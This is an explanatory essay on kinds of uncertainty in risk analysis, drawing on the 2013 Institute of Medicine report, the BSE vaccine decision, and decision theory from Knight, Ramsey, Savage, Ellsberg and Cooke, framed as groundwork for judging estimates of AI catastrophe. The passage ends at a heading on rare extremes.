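# Variability, model and parameter uncertainty, and deep uncertainty, and where estimates of AI catastrophe belong among them

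## The three kinds of uncertainty in the 2013 report

Uncertainty in risk analysis covers several different conditions. A regulator may know how a pollutant harms people but not who will breathe it, or know who will breathe it but not whether it is harmful. Analysts distinguish these conditions because they call for different remedies. More measurement helps with some and expert judgment with others, but sometimes nothing helps before a decision must be made. The distinctions also matter for estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or lasting harm of comparable severity. Specialists' estimates differ very widely, and how they can be used depends partly on the kind of uncertainty behind them.

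*Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), a report from the Institute of Medicine, sorts uncertainty into three kinds. The Institute was the health branch of the US National Academies, private nonprofit bodies that advise the federal government on science. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requested the study and supported it under contract. Frank Sloan, an economist at Duke University, chaired the committee that wrote it, whose members came from fields including risk assessment, public health, decision analysis and law. Later writers often credit the report to the National Research Council, another branch of the Academies. This is an easy mistake to make because the Council's governing board approved the project and the Council had produced the earlier Academies reports on the subject.

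### What was going wrong at the EPA

Congress wrote phrases like "adequate margin of safety" into the statutes the EPA enforces, and in 1980 a federal appeals court upheld an EPA air standard on the ground that Congress meant the agency's head to act despite uncertainty. Uncertainty still held up decisions. The Institute of Medicine committee described a pattern in which someone argues that the science is unsettled and that more research will settle it, the EPA delays the rule, and the research either fails to settle the matter or raises new doubts. Meanwhile, people continue to be exposed to the pollutant. Such disputes delayed the risk assessment of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, for decades, according to *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report *Science and Decisions*.

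The committee also complained that EPA scientists had become very good at analysing uncertainty in estimates of harm to health but had paid much less attention to it elsewhere. A rule may also depend on what controls will cost and whether the technology will work, and those estimates can be just as uncertain. The committee feared that refining only the health estimate could leave officials falsely confident that they had dealt with the most important uncertainties. Some of the elaborate analyses had no bearing on the decision.

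So the committee wanted officials to begin by asking what kind of uncertainty they had in front of them.

### The definitions

Variability and heterogeneity, which statisticians also call aleatory uncertainty, are real differences between people, places or occasions. For example, winds shift, some people eat more fish than others, and some react more strongly to a chemical. The Institute of Medicine committee defines these as differences that decision makers cannot control and that more data can describe better but not reduce.

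The Institute of Medicine committee used the example of people who live around a petroleum refinery. The few at the fence may breathe more than ten times as much of its pollution as the average resident. Even a perfect survey would not narrow that gap, but a survey can let the agency divide the population into groups, each with a narrower range of exposure than the whole. The agency then faces a choice that an average would have hidden. It can set a standard strict enough for the people at the fence, which costs more than protecting the average resident requires, or set a looser one that may leave the people at the fence unprotected.

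Model and parameter uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is ignorance about how causes lead to effects. In parameter uncertainty, people agree on the form of the relationship but are unsure of a number in it. For example, everyone might agree that deaths from some disease rise in proportion to pollution. The best estimate might be that 10 percent more pollution brings 1 percent more deaths, but the true figure could be 0.5 or 1.5 percent.

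Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the form of the model itself. For example, toxicologists often have results from animals given high doses and need to know what low doses do to people. A straight line and a curve drawn through the same animal data can diverge widely when extended to untested doses, and the Institute of Medicine committee acknowledged that theory rarely indicates which to use. Analysts can check how well each form fits the existing data or compare the projections, but the committee said this does not always work. Research can in theory reduce both model and parameter uncertainty, which is the main practical difference between them and variability. Specialists can also sometimes quantify the uncertainty from existing studies and their own experience, though the committee did not regard this as a substitute for research.

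A range of risk estimates does not always show which kind of uncertainty produced it. A separate National Academies report gives the simple case of one agreed curve linking dose to harm. Analysts have to estimate the curve's coefficients, which is parameter uncertainty, and people receive different doses, which is variability. Either can turn the final risk figure into a range. A reader who sees only the range cannot tell whether some people are in much more danger than others or whether analysts are unsure how dangerous the substance is.

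Deep uncertainty is the condition in which even the means of describing the problem are missing or in dispute. The Institute of Medicine committee gave three accounts of it within a few pages, and they do not quite coincide. One concerns subject matter: deep uncertainty is about the fundamental processes or assumptions under a risk assessment. Another concerns time: further research will probably not reduce it before somebody has to decide. The committee took the remaining account from a 2003 work by the policy analyst Robert Lempert and his colleagues, who called uncertainty deep when the analysts have no answer, or "the parties to a decision cannot agree", on one or more of the following:

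- "the appropriate models" of how the variables in a system interact;
- the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
- "how to value the desirability of alternative outcomes".

Disagreement about value fits oddly with the other two, because no experiment would end it. Two people can accept every forecast about an oil spill and still disagree about how to weigh lost jobs against dead seabirds. By this definition, their disagreement is enough to make the uncertainty deep.

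One of the committee's environmental examples was predicting how radioactive material will move out of a buried nuclear waste repository over the next 100,000 years. Nobody has a record of anything comparable or will have one before governments must choose a site. In such conditions, the committee expected little from gathering data. It also expected little from expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining quantitative judgments from specialists, as long as the main parties disagree about the model, the starting probabilities or the costs. This is a strong claim, and it matters a great deal for AI because the numbers in dispute there are themselves expert judgments.

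### Why variability is on the list

The 2013 report counted variability as a kind of uncertainty, whereas earlier Academies reports on chemical risk, in 1983, 1994 and 2009, had treated the two as separate. A chapter of the 2009 report defined uncertainty as lack or incompleteness of information and variability as "true differences in attributes due to heterogeneity or diversity". By that definition, a toxicologist who knows precisely how much body weight varies among adults is not uncertain about body weight.

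The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) illustrates why the distinction matters with the distance from the Earth to the Moon. That distance was once hard to measure, and it also varies from about 221,460 to 252,710 miles because the orbit is an ellipse. An early astronomer with a few conflicting readings could have wrongly blamed the instruments for real differences or concluded that the Moon moved at random. A worse mistake was to assume that a few readings were enough to establish a single distance. The Council thought this mistake was the most likely one in health work. An agency that makes it when estimating a dose of poison gets an answer that is wrong for part of the population and may not even be a correct average.

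Another reason to distinguish uncertainty from variability is that officials respond to them differently. With uncertainty, they have to decide whether to pay for more research, while with variability they have to decide whom to protect. The 1994 report listed four ways to handle variability: ignore the differences, split the population into groups, use the average, or use the extreme case. Each is appropriate in some situations. For example, the EPA usually assumes that an adult weighs 70 kilograms, which is right to within 25 percent for most adults and therefore accurate enough for an agency to use, but would be a poor assumption for children.

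The 2013 Institute of Medicine committee put variability back among the types of uncertainty, partly because other fields, including climate research, already classified it that way. Its main reason was that variability, like other kinds of uncertainty, makes the consequences of a decision harder to foresee. An official setting a standard has to consider missing information, differences among the people the standard covers, and doubt about how large those differences are. The earlier reports had also told officials to consider both variability and uncertainty, so the disagreement is mostly about vocabulary.

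### Matching tools to kinds

The committee's guide for the EPA is a table with the kinds of uncertainty on one axis and the factors the law lets the agency consider on the other. Under some statutes, such as the one governing national air quality standards, the agency may consider only health. Under others, it must require the best available or best practicable technology. Still others, such as the drinking water law, include costs among the factors. The table below condenses the Institute of Medicine's version and adds the purpose of each analysis from its notes.

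| Kind of uncertainty | Health effects only | Technology availability | Costs and benefits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variability and heterogeneity | Safety or default factors if data are scarce; statistical distributions, including extremes, if not | Statistics for direct assessments and for analysing technology choices and risks | Statistics for cost-effectiveness, cost–benefit and multiattribute utility analysis | Find which populations, facilities or options differ, and by how much |
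| Model and parameter uncertainty | Expert judgment and safety or default factors if data are scarce; expert elicitation and probability distributions if not | Formal expert elicitation on availability; expert judgment on technology choices and risks | Expert judgment for cost-effectiveness, cost–benefit and decision analysis | Estimate how much the choice of model and parameter values changes the result |
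| Deep uncertainty | Scenario analysis and robust decision making | The same | The same | Find what could change the decision, whether to research it, and when to revisit the decision |

A safety factor is a fixed margin of protection. US pesticide law, for example, adds a tenfold margin for infants and children in certain cases. Multiattribute utility analysis scores each option on several objectives and combines the scores. Scenario analysis compares options across several possible futures without assigning probabilities to them, and robust decision making looks for options that do acceptably in most of those futures.

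The biggest difference in the table is between deep uncertainty and the other two kinds. The committee said that when a decision takes costs into account, the main methods are the same for variability and for model and parameter uncertainty. Only the inputs change, from statistics to expert judgment, and in both cases the analyst multiplies probabilities by consequences. Under deep uncertainty, the committee thought probabilistic methods were less useful and called the purpose of the analysis "fundamentally different". It said analysts should describe various bad outcomes and ask whether a proposed rule would prevent them.

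One recommended tool sits awkwardly across that break. In its summary the Institute of Medicine committee listed value-of-information methods among those that can help under deep uncertainty. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, and the committee's own worked example shows what the calculation needs. A firm can take a safe $500,000, or gamble on a venture that pays $1 million if some event occurs and nothing if it does not. The event has a 40 percent chance. Without further information the safe option is better, since the gamble is worth $400,000 on average. A firm that could learn the answer in advance would gamble only when it was going to win, and would expect

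0.4 × $1,000,000 + 0.6 × $500,000 = $700,000.

The information is therefore worth $200,000. That calculation requires the 40 percent probability, but a weaker version of the idea works without one. *Synthesis and Recommendations*, the report's closing chapter, suggests asking whether even perfect information would change the decision. If it would not, the analysis is not worth doing.

### Calf serum and childhood vaccines

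The committee's example of a decision under deep uncertainty comes from Britain. In the mid-1980s, cattle there began to fall ill with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease that scientists attribute to prions, misfolded proteins that can make other proteins misfold. Manufacturers were growing some vaccines in a medium that contained serum from fetal calves. If the serum carried the disease, the programme that protected children from diphtheria and whooping cough might be giving them a fatal brain disease. Public health officials had to decide whether to stop the programme.

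Sir Michael Rawlins, a British clinical pharmacologist, described their position in a 2011 speech that the Institute of Medicine committee quoted. Officials presumed that BSE and scrapie, a long-familiar disease of sheep, came from the same prion, but nobody had shown it, and the experiments would take two or three years. Nobody knew whether a cow could pass the prion to her unborn calf. Finding out whether vaccines made with the serum contained infected material would also take two or three years, and finding out what dose would cause disease would take two.

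By contrast, officials understood the risk of suspending immunization well. If they stopped for three years while the experiments ran, the risk that lethal childhood infections would return "approached 100 percent", so they kept vaccinating. The committee reported that, luckily, no outbreak of BSE-related disease followed. That holds only if it refers to disease from the vaccines, because well over a hundred people in Britain later died of the human form of BSE, which investigators attribute mainly to infected beef.

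The choice was less stark than the account suggests, because officials could also change where the serum came from, and they did. A health minister told the British Parliament (Hansard, 2000) that the government's medicines advisers issued guidelines in March 1989, after which companies had to obtain bovine material from outside the United Kingdom. Vaccines made before then could have stayed in use until as late as November 1993. There was also the problem of what to tell parents. Farmers Weekly's *Health Dept played down BSE threat* (1999) reported that Sir Richard Southwood, who had chaired the scientific inquiry into BSE, later admitted that his committee had played down the possible threat from vaccines. The members feared that a stronger warning would frighten people away from vaccination and cause needless deaths.

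Rawlins thought the officials had reached the right conclusion, though perhaps not for the right reasons. Ignorance about the risk of infection and near-certainty about diphtheria were not enough to justify continuing. If the vaccine had been likely to infect every child who received it, stopping would have been correct despite the threat of diphtheria. By continuing to vaccinate, the officials in effect judged that the probability of infection was below some level, even though they could not say what the probability was.

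### Two kinds and a level

Every gap on Rawlins's list looks like ordinary model and parameter uncertainty. Whether two diseases share a cause is a question about the model, and the dose that causes illness is close to a textbook parameter. Research could answer these questions, and some answers had arrived by 2002, when a minister told Parliament that a 1999 European guideline classed fetal calf serum as having no detectable infectivity, and that processing had diluted the serum in one oral polio vaccine to an estimated one part in ten million (Hansard, 2002). The uncertainty was deep in the 1980s because children needed their injections before the results came in.

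The Institute of Medicine committee's three categories of uncertainty can overlap, although the summary, which only lists them, does not make this obvious. In the fuller text, the committee distinguished two categories by their nature, variability and model or parameter uncertainty, and then added deep uncertainty as a third "based on the level of uncertainty". Uncertainty of either nature can be deep, so a given doubt can be both epistemic and deep.

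Deep model uncertainty is easy to find, but deep variability is harder to make sense of, because the committee also wrote that variability occurs within a probability distribution that someone knows or could ascertain. In an example from the National Research Council's 1994 report, people's livers surely differ in how fast they break down the chemical ethylene dibromide, but a few measurements would not reveal how widely. The differences are variability, but not knowing their spread seems to be epistemic uncertainty. Cases like this are part of the reason theorists dispute whether the kinds of uncertainty are really distinct.

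Whether uncertainty is deep also depends on who is deciding and when. Two agencies may face the same science, but if one must rule this month and the other can wait five years, only the first faces deep uncertainty under the committee's time-based definition. That may be why the committee, in *Synthesis and Recommendations*, asked the EPA to tell the public which uncertainties it could and could not reduce in the near term.

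## Theoretical arguments about whether the kinds differ

The Institute of Medicine committee recommended separate tools for deep uncertainty because it thought probabilities were of little use there. Many theorists disagree, arguing that a reasonable person can always give a probability, so deep uncertainty is only ordinary uncertainty that nobody has quantified. Others question the distinction between variability and ignorance, which may depend more on how analysts describe a problem than on the problem itself.

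### Knight and Keynes on what nobody can calculate

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest. A champagne maker loses some bottles to bursting, but the share lost hardly changes, so the maker treats breakage as a cost and passes it on to customers. Building owners can likewise turn the risk of fire into a cost by buying insurance, which pools the risk across many owners. Knight concluded that measurable risks become fixed costs and that profit comes from bearing the uncertainty nobody can pool in this way.

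In an earlier chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight distinguished probabilities that people calculate, as for a perfect die, from those they get by counting, as for house fires. Neither method helps a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, because there are too few similar decisions to tally, so the manufacturer can only estimate. People also judge how good their estimates are and may express that judgment as a fraction, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat the fraction as an objective probability.

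Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty less sharply than his later reputation suggests. He wrote that cases lie on a continuum from a uniform group of fire risks to a unique judgment. He also offered "objective" and "subjective" probability as alternative names for risk and uncertainty. He conceded that for a person facing a single, isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable.

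The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, did not count roulette as uncertain and thought the weather only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, and the social position of the wealthy in 1970, about which he wrote, "We simply do not know." He argued that people who have to decide anyway act as if they had calculated the probabilities, when in fact they assume that the present will continue or copy everyone else. He thought these conventions could collapse suddenly because they had so little basis.

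### The betting argument

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already given an answer when he criticized an earlier book by Keynes. His essay *Truth and probability*, written in 1926 (Ramsey, 1931), proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the bets they would accept. Someone who needs odds of at least 2 to 1 before backing an event believes in it to degree 1/3. This method requires no statistics, so it can be applied to a war as well as to roulette. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory.

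Ramsey also argued that these degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, because anyone who breaks the rules can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose a woman will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if war breaks out within five years, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. A bookmaker who sells her both collects $1.20 and pays out only $1 in either case. If she will sell each ticket for 40 cents, the bookmaker can buy both for 80 cents and collect $1. She avoids a certain loss only if her two prices add up to $1, just as the probabilities of war and no war must add up to 1.

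The argument assumes that she has a single price at which she would either buy or sell, and Keynes could have rejected that assumption. Suppose she will buy the war ticket only at 20 cents or less and sell it only at 70 cents or more, and will buy the peace ticket only at 30 cents or less and sell it only at 80 cents or more. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her, and she has not revealed a probability. The argument also assumes that she values money in proportion to the amount, that someone will eventually settle the bet, and that she cannot influence the result. The last assumption does not always hold. In *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* (2014), Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has spent decades measuring expert judgment, says that no lottery can reveal the probability that he will clean his cellar next week, because a million-dollar prize would make him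 clean it.

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage published a version of the argument that doesn't need a bookmaker. He listed conditions that a person's preferences among actions should meet to be reasonable. For example, the person must be able to rank every pair of actions, and changing the size of a prize must not change which event they would rather bet on to win it. Savage proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if multiplying utilities (numbers for how much they want each outcome) by one definite set of probabilities. Suppose someone would rather have a bet that pays $10,000 if France wins the next World Cup than 12 of the 100 tickets in a raffle for the same prize, but would rather have 13 tickets than the bet. Their probability that France wins is then between 12 and 13 percent.

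Heal and Millner (2014) explain in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics* that if Savage's conditions are right, even a person with no information should act on some probability, and it does not matter where that probability comes from. Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty would then not exist, at least for an individual. Savage himself was more cautious and recommended the theory only for "small worlds" in which people can examine every possibility before they act. He also complained that it gave him no way to record which of his probabilities he felt sure of.

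### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found a simple case in which many people break Savage's conditions. He asked readers to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in a proportion they do not know. One ball will be drawn at random. Readers first choose whether they would rather win $100 if the ball is red or if it is black. Then, with the same urn, they choose whether they would rather win $100 if it is either red or yellow, or if it is either black or yellow.

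Many people choose red in the first pair and black-or-yellow in the second. Both choices seem sensible, since each bet has a known chance of winning, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. But no probability for black fits them both. A person who maximizes expected winnings and prefers red to black must think that

P(black) < P(red) = 1/3.

Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > 1/3 + P(yellow),

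and after subtracting P(yellow) from both sides, P(black) > 1/3.

These people break what Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two actions give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. A yellow ball wins nothing under either bet in the first pair and $100 under either bet in the second, so yellow should be ignored, which leaves the same choice between red and black in both pairs. Simple pessimism about payoffs does not explain the pattern, because all four bets have the same best result ($100) and the same worst ($0).

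Ellsberg gathered his evidence by informally questioning people he knew, many of them leading theorists. Some, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others broke them cheerfully, and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa broke them but felt guilty. Ellsberg gave most weight to people who reconsidered and still wanted their original choices, as Savage did when Ellsberg last tested him.

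Later experiments have not settled how common or persistent the pattern is. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the number of red balls at which people became indifferent between the bets. The assumption that people treat the unknown colours as equally likely predicted their choices best, and dislike of the unknown odds was only a secondary effect. Cooke cites a 1968 study in which business executives willingly corrected their violations once they saw them. But when the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky explained Savage's principle to participants in 1974, many kept violating it. Heal and Millner report that Millner and colleagues adapted Ellsberg's test for climate scientists and found that no subjective probabilities could capture some of the scientists' beliefs about how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles.

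Cooke classes the pattern with other common errors in reasoning. People often judge that a man is more likely to be a jazz musician and an accountant than to be a jazz musician, and nobody rewrites logic to suit them. A coin makes this case stronger. Someone who dislikes betting on black could toss a fair coin to choose between black and yellow. With *b* black balls in the urn, the chance of winning is then

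½ × *b*/90 + ½ × (60 − *b*)/90 = 1/3,

which is the chance of winning on red, whatever *b* is. Ellsberg noted that Raiffa had let students randomize in this way and allowed that it might change their choices. But the trick works only for someone free to bet on either colour. A health agency loses if a chemical turns out to be harmful, and it has no way to arrange to win instead.

Ellsberg's own explanation was that people consider the quality of their information as well as the odds. He called poor quality "ambiguity" and said it is high when evidence is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. A person can use all the available evidence to reach a best estimate and still have little confidence in it. Heal and Millner, who review the dispute, doubt that anyone will find a decisive argument for either side, and that seems right. The urn example shows that a thoughtful person can have beliefs that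 no single probability represents, but not that anyone must have such beliefs.

### Ranges of probability

The urn also suggests representing belief with a set or range of probabilities instead of one number, an approach called imprecise probability. A reasonable person knows that red has probability 1/3 and that black has some probability between 0 and 2/3, and could keep that whole range. The British statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of imprecise probability in 1991 that dropped the requirement of a single price. In his theory, the lower end of the range is the most a person would pay for a $1 ticket, and the upper end is the least the person would sell it for.

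A range of probabilities does not by itself determine which option to choose. In 1989, the Israeli economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the maxmin rule. The chooser works out each option's expected result under every probability in the set, then picks the option whose lowest expected result is highest. Applied to Ellsberg's bets, with money standing in for utility, the rule gives the following results.

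| $100 if the ball is | Expected winnings across the set | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 to $66.67 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 to $100 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

The rule leads to the choices many people make, red and then black-or-yellow, because it uses a different probability of black for each bet. Savage's theory forbids this.

The maxmin rule is extremely cautious because it counts only the worst distribution in the set, however implausible. Heal and Millner describe less cautious rules that give each distribution a weight, but someone has to choose the weights by judgment, which brings back much of what the range was meant to avoid. Cooke objects that the ends of a range are also exact numbers. An expert who cannot choose between 30 and 35 percent may be no better at deciding whether the range should end at 50 or 55 percent.

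Another difficulty is that learning something can widen a range of probabilities, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion. A friend sees both results and reveals only whether they match, with heads matching black and tails matching red. Before the friend speaks, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2. Let *p* be the unknown share of black balls. The probability of a match is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½, and the probability of heads together with a match is ½*p*. If the friend announces a match, the probability of heads therefore becomes *p*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the friend announces no match, it becomes 1 − *p*, which has the same range.

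So either answer turns a precise probability into a range that rules nothing out. A ticket worth $100 on heads has a maxmin value of $50 before the friend speaks and $0 afterwards, so its owner has a reason to pay the friend to keep quiet. In Savage's theory, free information can be useless but never harmful. Defenders of ranges reply that the widening is correct, because the owner has learned that the question about the coin is now the same as a question about the ball, on which there is no evidence.

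Ranges can also leave people undecided. Some theorists prefer a less pessimistic rule than maxmin, in which one option beats another only if it does better under every probability in the set. But then the bet on black, worth between $0 and $66.67, is neither better nor worse than $20 in cash. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that people who use ranges may pass up certain gains. Suppose they are offered two bets on Ellsberg's urn, one after the other. The first pays $15 if the ball is black and costs $10 if it is not, and the second reverses these payoffs, so taking both guarantees $5. The bets' lowest expected values are −$10 and −$1.67, so a person who applies maxmin to each separately refuses both. Anyone with a single probability for black would accept at least one, since the first is favourable if that probability is above 40 percent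 and the second if it is below 60 percent. A person who knows that both offers are coming can evaluate them together and take the $5, but people often don't know about the second offer in advance.

### What makes a coin toss random

A tossed coin is the standard example of aleatory uncertainty, which more data can describe but not remove. But a coin obeys the laws of mechanics, so anyone who can measure its starting speed and spin can predict how it will land. In 2007, the statistician Persi Diaconis and two colleagues described a machine that launches a coin so consistently that it always lands the same way up. The apparent chance in a coin toss is therefore ignorance of how the coin was launched.

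Knight wrote that if nature follows laws, then "dice made alike and thrown alike will fall alike", and complete knowledge would leave no probability. He could not accept that conclusion. He thought people have positive knowledge that nothing favours heads over tails. He also suspected that the world contains some real indeterminacy, a question few engineers want to settle before they design a bridge.

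*Aleatory or Epistemic? Does It Matter?* (2009), by the structural engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, makes the distinction depend on the model an analyst has chosen. Uncertainty is epistemic if the analyst sees a prospect of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatory in a model that gives heads a probability of 1/2, but epistemic in a model that includes the coin's speed and spin, because the analyst could reduce it by measuring them with a high-speed camera.

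The classification still matters inside a given model, because shared ignorance makes failures correlated, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stressed. Suppose ten bridges each have a 1 percent chance of collapsing in a severe storm. If that chance comes from independent flaws in each bridge's steel, the probability that all ten collapse is 0.01 to the tenth power, or practically zero. If it comes from doubt about a formula the designers used for every bridge, the probability that all ten collapse is 1 percent.

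This partly undermines the 2013 report's definition of variability as differences that nobody can reduce. The definition still holds in part, because people near a refinery breathe different amounts of pollution whichever model is used. But the uncertainty about a particular person does depend on the model, and learning that person's address reduces it. Variability is therefore easiest to identify in a population. For an event that can happen only once, calling the uncertainty aleatory mostly means that nobody knows how to reduce it.

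### Other ways of sorting uncertainty

Some theorists sort uncertainty by what analysts do about it. In 1996 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, described six levels of treatment. At the lowest, analysts only identify the hazard. At the next three, they estimate the worst case, a plausible upper bound, or a best estimate. The fifth level is a full probability distribution, and the sixth is a family of distributions that shows disagreement about models separately from randomness. Under this scheme, analysts who understand a hazard poorly still use probabilities, adding more distributions if the stakes justify the work, whereas deep uncertainty in the Institute of Medicine's table leads analysts away from probabilities.

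In 2003, the policy analyst Warren Walker and his colleagues proposed describing each uncertainty by its location, level and nature. Location is where in the analysis the uncertainty arises, such as the inputs or the model. Level is how much people know, from near-certainty to total ignorance. Nature is whether the uncertainty comes from variability or lack of knowledge. This avoids the overlap in the Institute of Medicine's categories, which combine two natures and a level in one list. For example, the uncertainty about the infectious dose of BSE in a vaccine was located in a parameter and came from lack of knowledge, and in the 1980s its level was close to total ignorance.

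Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, divide the level more finely, into five steps between complete certainty and total ignorance:

1. The future is clear enough that analysts need only test small changes in their assumptions.
2. Analysts can give the possible futures probabilities.
3. They can rank the futures from more to less likely, but not put numbers on them.
4. They can list the futures but not rank them, because they lack the knowledge or because the decision makers disagree.
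5. They know only that they do not know.

The fourth step contains the definition of deep uncertainty that the Institute of Medicine committee borrowed from Lempert. By Savage's reasoning, no individual can be at this step, because anyone who would rather stake a prize on one future than on another has ranked them, but a group can easily be there if its members rank the futures differently.

These schemes also classify some uncertainties differently. The Institute of Medicine committee thought experts could often quantify doubt about which model is right, but Walker and colleagues list doubt about a model's structure among the uncertainties that analysts cannot treat with probabilities. An agency extending animal results to low human doses, which is the committee's own example, would get different advice depending on which classification it followed.

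### Cooke's case for always using numbers

Cooke thinks that talk of deep uncertainty has become an excuse. His main practical argument is that confidence expressed in words cannot be combined across claims. A 2010 National Research Council report on climate change expressed high confidence, meaning at least 8 chances in 10, in each of six conclusions. If each has exactly an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent, depending on how the conclusions are related, and the report's wording is not enough to determine it. In Cooke's simpler example, one can be highly confident that a random whole number from 1 to 10 is below 9, and highly confident that it is above 2, but the chance of both is only 60 percent.

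Cooke also objects to the phrase "we don't know the probability distribution", because it treats a probability as a fact about the world that someone has failed to look up. In his view, a degree of belief is a fact about a person, who can find it by introspection, so "there is nothing to not know". He thinks that economists who cite Knight have misread him, since Knight equated uncertainty with subjective probability and lacked only the means to measure it, which Ramsey later supplied. Cooke is right that Knight equated the two. Knight also expected people betting on an urn of unknown contents to treat the colours as equally likely, but Ellsberg found that they often do not.

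Cooke adds that some uncertainty seems deep only because its terms are vague, and he calls this shallow uncertainty. For example, economists argue about the rate at which society discounts the future without agreeing on what would count as measuring it, and no method can quantify doubt about an undefined term. He also cites a precedent from artificial intelligence, where researchers tried many substitutes for probability in the 1980s. He counted terms from the competing approaches in the proceedings of the field's main conference on uncertainty, and the share from the probabilistic approach rose from 26 percent in 1985 to 97 percent in 2012. This shows which tools worked for building software, but a word count is weak evidence about how governments should make decisions.

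Cooke calls partial belief personal and says we should expect experts to disagree where the science is unfinished. Deep-uncertainty analysts can accept this, because much of the uncertainty they call deep belongs to groups rather than individuals. Savage's theorem concerns one person with one set of preferences, but an agency that must answer to an oil company and a fishing town has no single set to start from. Cooke proposes that experts agree in advance to combine their judgments by a method that weights each expert by how well they do on test questions. This can deal with disagreement about facts, but not about what is worth protecting.

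The analysts also reply that a list of possibilities may omit the one that matters. According to Heal and Millner, nobody recognized until the 1990s that climate change might disrupt the circulation of the Atlantic Ocean. A careful forecaster in 1980 could have given coherent probabilities for the effects of warming and left this one out. The forecaster could have reserved some probability for surprises, but it is hard to plan for an unspecified effect.

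Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that applied work in the field is mostly about this earlier stage, when people decide which options and possibilities to consider. One of his examples is Boston's water supply. The usual approach would be to forecast the region's climate in detail and then look for a plan to suit it. The engineer Casey Brown and his colleagues instead started from the existing reservoirs and a target, a 95 percent chance of meeting all demand in any given year. They then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the system miss the target. That left two possibilities, that the climate would be too dry or that it would be wet enough, and they only had to estimate the probability that it would be too dry.

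The simplification loses information, because "too dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a disaster. It reduces the role of probability in a decision but does not eliminate it. Cooke and his opponents are closer on this point than their language suggests, since he too thinks that analysts need not combine experts' judgments when the raw answers are enough to decide. They disagree mainly about what to do when the decision depends on a probability that the experts or the parties cannot agree on.

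### The missing test for depth

To follow the Institute of Medicine's advice, an agency has to know which kind of uncertainty it faces. Appendix A of the 2013 report acknowledges that "there is no operational definition" of the point at which disagreement about models becomes deep uncertainty. The institute's committee added that the line is not always absolute and can move. Some unknowns about a nuclear waste site may become less deep over time, and others deeper.

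Ellsberg's rough test for an individual is whether the person's considered choices fit any probability. Nobody has an equivalent for a group of experts or a country. Such a test would have to specify how many specialists must dissent, how far apart their numbers must be, and how long they must have failed to persuade one another before uncertainty counts as deep. The committee suggested that in some cases an agency could both calculate expected results and test its options against scenarios.

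## Statistical data and competing models

Theorists' doubts about probability matter least for variability, because analysts can often measure how much people or places differ. The frequency of rare events is harder to measure because they leave few records. The hardest problem is choosing between models that fit the existing records about equally well but give different predictions where there are no records.

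### Measuring how people differ

Suppose an agency wants to know how much fish people eat from a polluted lake. It surveys a few hundred residents, chooses a family of curves with roughly the right shape, and estimates the parameters that specify one curve in that family. Quantities like this often follow a lognormal distribution, which means their logarithms follow a bell curve. Suppose the median resident eats 10 grams a day and about two-thirds of residents eat between 3.3 and 30 grams. The mean is then about 18 grams, because a few heavy eaters pull it up. About 29 percent of residents eat more than the mean, and 5 percent eat more than 61 grams.

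An average can also hide a group at higher risk. Suppose 10,000 people near a refinery each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting cancer from it, and 100,000 people farther away each have a 1 in 100,000 chance. The average risk is 1 in 55,000, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second, and half of the expected cancers are in the smaller group. The Institute of Medicine committee said analysts often compare regulatory options by calculating two risks for each, one for the average person and one for the most exposed or most sensitive person. In a 2001 review of arsenic in drinking water, scientists estimated the risks of bladder and lung cancer at four concentrations, from 3 to 20 parts per billion, and left the EPA to decide which risk was acceptable.

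An older approach is to use a cautious value for every input, but the caution compounds. Suppose a person's risk is the product of three independent lognormal quantities with equal spreads, and the analyst sets each at a value that only 1 person in 20 exceeds. Only about 1 person in 450 will have a risk above the result. An agency might want that much caution, but the 2009 National Academies report warned that such calculations usually land at an unknown point in the distribution. Officials who have the full distribution can choose the point themselves.

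### Rare extremes and the New Orleans levees

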